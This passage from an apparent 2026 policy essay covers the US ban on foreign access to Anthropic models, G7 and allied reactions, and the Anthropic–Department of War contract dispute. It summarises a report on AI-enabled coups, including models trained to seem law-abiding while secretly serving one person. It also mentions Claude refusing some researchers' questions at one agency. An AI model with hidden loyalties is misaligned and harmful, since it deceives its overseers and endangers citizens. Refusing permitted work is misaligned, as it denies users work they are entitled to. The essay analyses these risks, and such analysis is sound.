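The G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains in France from 15 to 17 June, while the ban was in force. At the opening dinner, several delegations asked Lutnick about wider access, and diplomats began to talk of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. On the last day, the leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives.

Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, whose government had just shut down Amodei's newest products. According to The Indian Express, Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on access to frontier models, on the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and on trade in chips and components that excluded China. Sam Altman wanted an international forum to set testing standards and analyse risks. According to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*,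 he told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities to "AI labs like mine" and said that "the citizens of the free world make the rules". He spoke five days after a letter from one official had set a rule for all of those citizens.

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition. Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the ban a "strictly nationalist" reaction. He wanted democracies to cooperate in keeping advanced AI from authoritarian governments, and he promised more money for French AI in case they failed to cooperate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might turn it off at any moment.

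Narendra Modi, whose country V-Dem calls an autocracy, said that democratic nations needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their infrastructure, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. The article also reported, without giving a source, that Washington had refused a request for an exemption from Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister. The G7 reached no agreement on trusted partners. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reported that no binding commitments came out of the lunch. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess AI's effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs.

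### What each government could decide

In June, governments had very different powers over the same technology:

| Government | Could decide | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Who lost access, who got it back first and on what terms | Whether foreign customers would trust American models afterwards |
| United Kingdom | Whether to test the models that American companies offered it | Whether it was exempt from the ban |
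| France | What the G7 discussed, and how much to spend on French AI | When French users got Fable back |
| India | Whether to pay for models of its own | Whether its banks and power companies kept Mythos |
| European Union | What rules American models must meet in Europe | Whether American companies kept selling there |
| United Arab Emirates | Whether to provide land, power and money for the campus | Whether advanced American chips arrived |
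| Netherlands | Whether ASML could export its chip-making machines | Whether Dutch users kept access to a model |

The Dutch government could in principle have threatened to withhold ASML's machines. But chip factories would have kept running on the machines they already had, so withholding new ones would have taken months or years to hurt and would have lost ASML a great deal of business. The coalition's members depend on each other, but the United States can cut off access much faster than the others because it could switch off a model in an evening.

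### Leading and ruling

If one member of a coalition can cut off the others whenever it chooses, the members aren't ruling jointly, even if that member behaves well. The philosopher Philip Pettit similarly argues that a person whose master never interferes with him still isn't free, because he depends on the master's goodwill. Likewise, Britain regained access to Fable within three weeks but had no way to make that happen.

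Voting theory gives a rough measure of the difference. Suppose the governments of a five-country coalition agree one at a time, in random order, to cut off a partner. A country's power is the share of possible orders in which its agreement settles the matter. If the United States can act alone, its share is 100% and the others have none. If a cut-off instead needs the United States and at least two of the other four, the American agreement settles the matter only when it comes third, fourth or fifth. The American share then falls to 60%, and each of the others has 10%. The United States would still be by far the most powerful member and could still veto any cut-off, but Lutnick would have had to persuade two other governments.

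Advocates of the coalition could answer that it needs a leader more than votes. NATO has lasted since 1949 although an American president alone decides whether to fire most of its nuclear weapons, and its other members joined knowing this. On the day the government lifted the controls, the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, compared the capabilities of the most advanced AI models to those of nuclear weapons. But the obvious response to such an arrangement is for an ally to build its own weapons, as France did, partly because Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris.

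The ban also showed how little foreigners benefit from American accountability. American voters can punish the president for banning Fable, but Canadians can't, and Carney could only ask. Accepting American leadership may still be sensible for Canada if the alternative is depending on China, but Canada would have to trust a foreign electorate.

### The American reply

Officials in Washington have a serious argument that a company's home government must answer for the company's technology. If criminals had used Fable to shut down hospitals, the victims would have blamed Anthropic and the US government, and only the US government had legal power over the company. It also had to act quickly. A committee of ten countries might have argued for weeks while attackers used the flaw, and each additional government told about the flaw could have leaked it. Most governments in the same position would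 probably want the same power.

The order's weak point is that it applied only to foreigners, although a flaw in Fable's safeguards was as useful to a criminal in Ohio as to one in Romania. The reason was probably legal. The government could already use export controls, whereas the executive order Trump had signed on 2 June only created a voluntary system for testing models before release, so officials may have used the one strong tool they had. That would help explain the ban, but nationality was still a poor guide to who was dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had even helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards before the launch.

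The reply would justify a short suspension better than an unlimited one. The coalition could let the host country suspend access immediately for, say, 14 days, with the suspension ending then unless two partners agreed to extend it. The June ban lasted 18 days, so the partners would have voted once, after hearing the evidence. The American government would have to share what it knew by then, which it may not want to do, but refusing to explain the ban to its closest allies after two weeks would mean asking them for obedience more than cooperation.

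The same dispute returned in September over testing. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the company had said no organisation outside the United States had access to it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Later that month, the White House asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official giving the reason as "Because they're American companies". The White House wanted time to secure American systems before foreign governments saw what the models could do.

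That is a better argument than the one for the June ban, since a model that finds flaws in American power grids is dangerous even if an ally has it. But AISI has some of the world's best testers, who might have found faults that the Americans missed if they had kept their access. In October the administration reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. So allies can sometimes persuade the United States to change a decision, but they can't overrule it.

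### How the allies responded

Some European lawmakers called the American power over access a "kill switch" and said it proved the European Union needed its own AI. The European Commission had proposed laws to strengthen European cloud, AI and chip companies, and planned large computing centres called AI "gigafactories", although critics say Europe is years behind. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was more conciliatory at Évian, saying it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to use the best models. Access was still contentious at NATO's Ankara summit in July because Washington decided which allies could use the most capable models for cyber operations (Stanciuc, 2026, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*).

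At Évian, two AI executives argued for independence. Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral said that the main question for other countries was who controlled their AI supply, and Aidan Gomez of Canada's Cohere said that relying on a few American companies harmed allies' sovereignty. Both had a commercial interest in this argument because their companies sell alternatives to American models, but the ban had just given them a strong example of the risk they described.

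*Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) reports that advisers to Andy Burnham, who later succeeded Starmer as prime minister, were working on a plan to reduce Britain's dependence on American technology. As prime minister, Burnham has offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could help write one set of global standards, and he plans to make the subject the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

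In India the ban revived an old argument about whether to build national AI infrastructure, invest in open-source models or keep relying on foreign ones. The government had already chosen the Indian company Sarvam in 2025 to train a national model, and South Korea had picked five teams for a similar project. These models will probably be weaker than the best American ones, and their developers still need foreign chips. But national models reduce the danger exposed in June. If Washington stops selling to a country that runs its own model on chips it already has, that country may fall behind, but its hospitals will still have a working system.

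Open-weight models offer the same protection more cheaply. Kahn noted that more American companies were considering them after the ban, and that the most capable ones were Chinese. If a government copies such a model onto its own computers, neither Washington nor Beijing can cut off its access, though the model keeps whatever its Chinese developer trained into it. The ban was meant to protect the democracies' technology, but it also gave them a reason to use Chinese models.

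New international bodies have been slower to appear. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he was discussing with the G7 a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The board was still only an idea. The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration went further on 15 November, when they agreed to set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. Access to frontier models isn't among these topics, so a signatory can help protect the supply chain and still lose access to the models it produces. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded by repeating China's objection to ideological blocs. The objection fits this pact poorly, because its signatories include both Japan and Qatar, which is not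 a democracy.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed a different kind of coalition in a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They wanted countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union to open their combined markets only to companies that accepted safety tests and independent audits. This would reverse the balance of power in June, because the customers would be the ones threatening to leave. It would work only if the countries stayed together, and an American company could try to split them by offering one of them early access. LaForge and Orr's list includes no closed autocracies, so it looks more like a coalition of democracies than the one that met in San Francisco, though it also leaves out the United States.

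## What limits democracies' own use of AI

LaForge and Orr left the United States out of their coalition, but most other plans have it lead. Those plans assume that American laws and institutions would stop an American government from using powerful AI against its own citizens. Dario Amodei relies on this assumption too, although he doubts that current law is strong enough. In January 2026 he compared democracies to an immune system, because they are needed to fight off autocracies but can also turn on their own people.

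### Orders that nobody refuses

A constitution can't stop a president who ignores it unless somebody, such as a general told to send troops into parliament, refuses his orders. South Korea's parliament was able to vote down martial law in 2024 partly because soldiers and police were slow to carry out the president's orders, as the Constitutional Court noted when it removed him from office.

Democracies have laws that keep their armies and intelligence agencies from acting against their own people. Those laws work partly because such an operation would need thousands of people, any of whom might resign or call a newspaper. Amodei worried that because AI tools need so few operators, a government could use them to get around both the laws and the norms behind them. He also said that some democracies' safeguards were already eroding.

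Suppose a plan to cancel an election needs ten commanders, and each has a one-in-five chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If AI takes over the work of eight of them, the chance that the remaining two both obey is 64%. Real officers watch each other, so one refusal may lead to several more, or everyone may wait for somebody else to go first. That would change the exact figures, but the plan would still be less likely to face a refusal with fewer people in it.

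Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described three ways this could lead to a coup in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought:

- A head of state or a general could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally.
- A developer, or a spy inside its company, could train a model to seem law-abiding while secretly serving one person. The army and the civil service might then buy it without knowing.
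- A small group could keep the most capable models for itself and use them to plan a takeover or design weapons, while everyone who might resist had weaker ones.

Secret loyalty would be the hardest to stop, because no officer would receive an order they could refuse. Davidson and his colleagues wanted military and government AI to follow the law rather than any one person, outsiders to audit models for secret loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the same capabilities. They had no real case to study, so their report can show how such a coup could happen but not how likely it is.

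AI might also strengthen the check on rulers. A developer can train a model to refuse unlawful orders, as Anthropic tries to do with Claude's constitution. Every copy of the model might then refuse, whereas a general can bully or replace soldiers one at a time. But this check depends on the developer and on a government willing to use a model that may refuse its orders.

### What Amodei's rule decides

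Amodei proposed that democracies use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". Taken literally, this could rule out almost anything, since autocracies have armies and spies too. The rule makes sense if it concerns what makes a government autocratic, which is its power to silence or outlast the people who could remove it. The rule settles some cases in each of the four uses of AI that Amodei discussed.

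Amodei's clearest limit is on domestic mass **surveillance**, which he called "entirely illegitimate" even where it is legal. He thought the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without breaking the constitution. In the past, nobody could have listened to all those recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He wanted new laws against this, or perhaps a constitutional amendment.

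The rule leaves open whether the United States may do the same to people in Jakarta or Berlin. Most democracies spy on foreigners, so doing it with AI wouldn't obviously make them more like China. But if an agency sorts an Indonesian's messages by political opinion, the effect on her is much the same whether the agency is American or Chinese. Amodei's June 2026 plan might also weaken the protection at home. He wants coalition members to share the intelligence their AI collects, so a government could learn about its own citizens from a partner whose laws protect only the partner's citizens.

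Domestic mass **propaganda** was Amodei's other red line. A government that gave every citizen an AI companion designed to make them loyal to the ruling party would plainly cross it. A health ministry whose chatbot openly encourages parents to vaccinate their children probably wouldn't, because parents would know the message came from the ministry and could hear from critics. Many cases are less clear, such as a ministry that tailors its messages to each parent's fears. The red line also doesn't cover using AI to persuade people in other countries, which Amodei had recommended in 2024.

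Amodei drew no firm line on autonomous weapons. Ukraine has a good reason to want a drone that can still hit a tank after Russian jamming has cut its link to the pilot. The rule would allow this but forbid using the same drone against protesters in Kyiv. But a government buys drones before anyone knows how a future president will use them. Amodei's main fear was that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", so he asked for more oversight, perhaps by branches other than the executive.

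Amodei's rule is hardest to enforce for **strategic advice**. He imagined a "virtual Bismarck" that could advise a leader on diplomacy and war. The real Bismarck unified Germany, but he also governed Prussia for four years without the parliamentary approval of the budget that its constitution required. A president might ask the same AI adviser how to defend Taiwan and how to postpone an election. The rule allows only the first request, but few people would learn if the president made the second.

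### The dispute over Claude

A month after Amodei published the rule, Anthropic had to defend such limits against its most powerful customer. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department's terms allowed some uses that ordinary customers' terms did not, including offensive cyber operations, but had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude or technically block a forbidden use.

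In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance, though the surveillance ban did not protect foreigners. Amodei thought existing law had not been written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He said Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that would weaken as models improved.

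On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk to national security, or might treat Claude as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply it without the restrictions.

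Amodei refused on 26 February. He said that private companies don't make military decisions, but that in a few cases "AI can undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

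Anthropic sued over both designations on 9 March, in separate courts. Later that month Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the ban. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, called her decision "a disgrace". The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges explained that they were weighing harm to "a single private company" against interfering with the military during an active conflict.

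In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that came after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands, and argued only that the government couldn't trust the company. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

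On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The government had shown that Claude refused some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by another firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic had already fixed the refusals.

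The rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. Lin read the law in her case as requiring a hostile motive, such as an intention to sabotage, and the appeals judges didn't dispute her finding that Anthropic had none. The majority read the law in their case as covering any supplier whose product might fail, whatever its intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malice. The courts do conflict on free speech, since the majority rejected Anthropic's claim that the designation was retaliation.

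The appeals ruling could affect more than one company's contracts. Davidson and his colleagues, like Amodei, want military AI that would refuse some orders, and the judges accepted a model's possible refusal as sufficient reason to exclude its maker. A model that stops because a court ordered it to is different from one that stops because its developer dislikes an operation, but a defence secretary could call both unreliable. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 17 former officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, warned that companies can't keep their safety promises if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

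On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. News reports up to 4 December mentioned no decision. While the ruling stands, the department can keep Claude out of its contracts, and contractors who use Claude in that work risk breaking the rules.

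Michael was still calling Anthropic a risk in late November. He told CNBC that the company's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin's account of the negotiations mentions only the two bans, so Michael was either describing other terms or exaggerating.

### What the other companies accepted

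The department had little trouble replacing Anthropic. By 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho. Hegseth's January order suggests that these contracts allow any lawful use.

In principles published in July, OpenAI said its contracts with the department prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for "high-stakes automated decisions", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On paper, two of these limits are close to the ones that Anthropic lost its contracts for demanding. If OpenAI's description is complete, the department objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's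 manner or its public criticism, which is roughly what Lin concluded. But the wording may give the department more room, and outsiders would need to read the contracts to know. For instance, a clause could prohibit only surveillance that existing law already forbids, which would add nothing to "all lawful uses".

A company's refusal, like a soldier's, therefore stops an order only if nobody else is willing to carry it out, and the department had at least eight other suppliers.

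### The case for leaving it to elected officials

The government's best argument is that Americans elected Trump and can replace his party, but have no vote over Amodei or Anthropic's position on weapons. A company that can decide which lawful operations the army may carry out has a power that voters can't take away. A future supplier might, for example, refuse to help defend Taiwan because it sells a lot in China. Trump made the argument crudely when he said the decision belonged to the commander-in-chief. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made it more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to the administration. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought a supplier the military depends on shouldn't keep control over lawful uses.

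The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that work without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. That makes its refusal to write Anthropic's two limits into the contract look odd. The department could reply that in the middle of a war it didn't want to argue with a supplier about what "mass surveillance" means.

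Parnell and Amodei disagree about what mass surveillance means. Parnell was probably referring to surveillance that the law already forbids. Amodei also meant legal practices, such as buying data about millions of Americans and analysing it with AI. Allowing "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does, and Congress wrote much of the relevant law before AI could read everything the government collects.

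The argument that elected officials should set these limits supports Congress and the courts at least as much as it supports the defence secretary. It justifies the department buying from someone else, as Lin said, but not barring contractors from all business with a critic, which makes it harder for voters to hear the criticism they need to judge their government. Amodei supports letting the government block dangerous models, but an administration that punishes its critics could abuse that power too. He asked for protections against political favouritism, but a court might take months to enforce them.

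### Limits that bind and limits that don't

Some limits on the government's use of AI have the force of law, but most of the new ones don't:

| Limit | Whom it binds | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches | The government | Judges, by reading it narrowly, or a constitutional amendment |
| The Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts using the army as police | The armed forces | Congress, and a president can use its exceptions |
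| The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons | The department | The defence secretary |
| A supplier's contract terms | The department, when it uses that supplier's models | The department, by switching suppliers |
| Amodei's four proposals of June 2026 | Nobody, unless legislators adopt them | Not applicable |
| The White House accord of September 2026 | Nobody, legally | Any company that signed it |

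In his June essay, Amodei first proposed that courts and legislators, as well as commanders, oversee autonomous weapons and the systems directing them. A legal panel or a court might hold an "off switch", or developers might train the weapons to check for legitimate authority and obey it. This would restore a check that is lost when AI replaces people who could refuse orders, because a president would again need somebody else's cooperation. But judges would have to know what the drones were doing. America's secret surveillance court shows the difficulty, since it usually hears only the government's side and has approved nearly all the requests it has received. An enemy might also fake the signal that switches the weapons off. Both problems are easier to handle when the weapons are used at home, where there is time for a hearing and no foreign army is interfering with the signal.

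His second proposal was to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including for law enforcement. Of the four, this would be the simplest to write into law and the hardest to oppose openly, because it wouldn't affect the defence of Ukraine or Taiwan. Without the ban, a city could buy armed drones that the army couldn't use there, because existing law restricts soldiers more than police.

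The third would close the data-broker gap. Since 2018 the police have generally needed a warrant to get a person's phone-location history from a phone company, but agencies can buy similar records from companies that collect them through apps. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this, but the Senate never voted on it. Officials argue that they shouldn't have to ignore data that any advertiser can buy. But the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people, and AI makes the records far more revealing than they were when agencies began buying them.

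Amodei's fourth proposal would give anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution or a tax penalty, access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. It resembles the right to a lawyer, which can be worth little without funding, since American public defenders are often badly overworked. It would also conflict with export controls, because the people most exposed to the government's power include immigrants facing deportation, and the June order cut off foreigners inside the United States from Anthropic's best models.

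The White House accord has gone further in practice than any of these, but it limits companies rather than the government. Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, signed it on 29 September, four days after Anthropic lost in the appeals court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. Administration officials met the companies in early December to set dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House said that each company had agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and that each "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January.

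The companies are also supposed to check that their models don't get into computer systems "in unexpected ways". These checks would help guard against loss of control, and an auditor might notice a model with a hidden loyalty if it looked for one. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the published milestones include no penalty for missing a date. The milestones don't mention surveillance or weapons, and the government promised nothing in them about its own use of AI.
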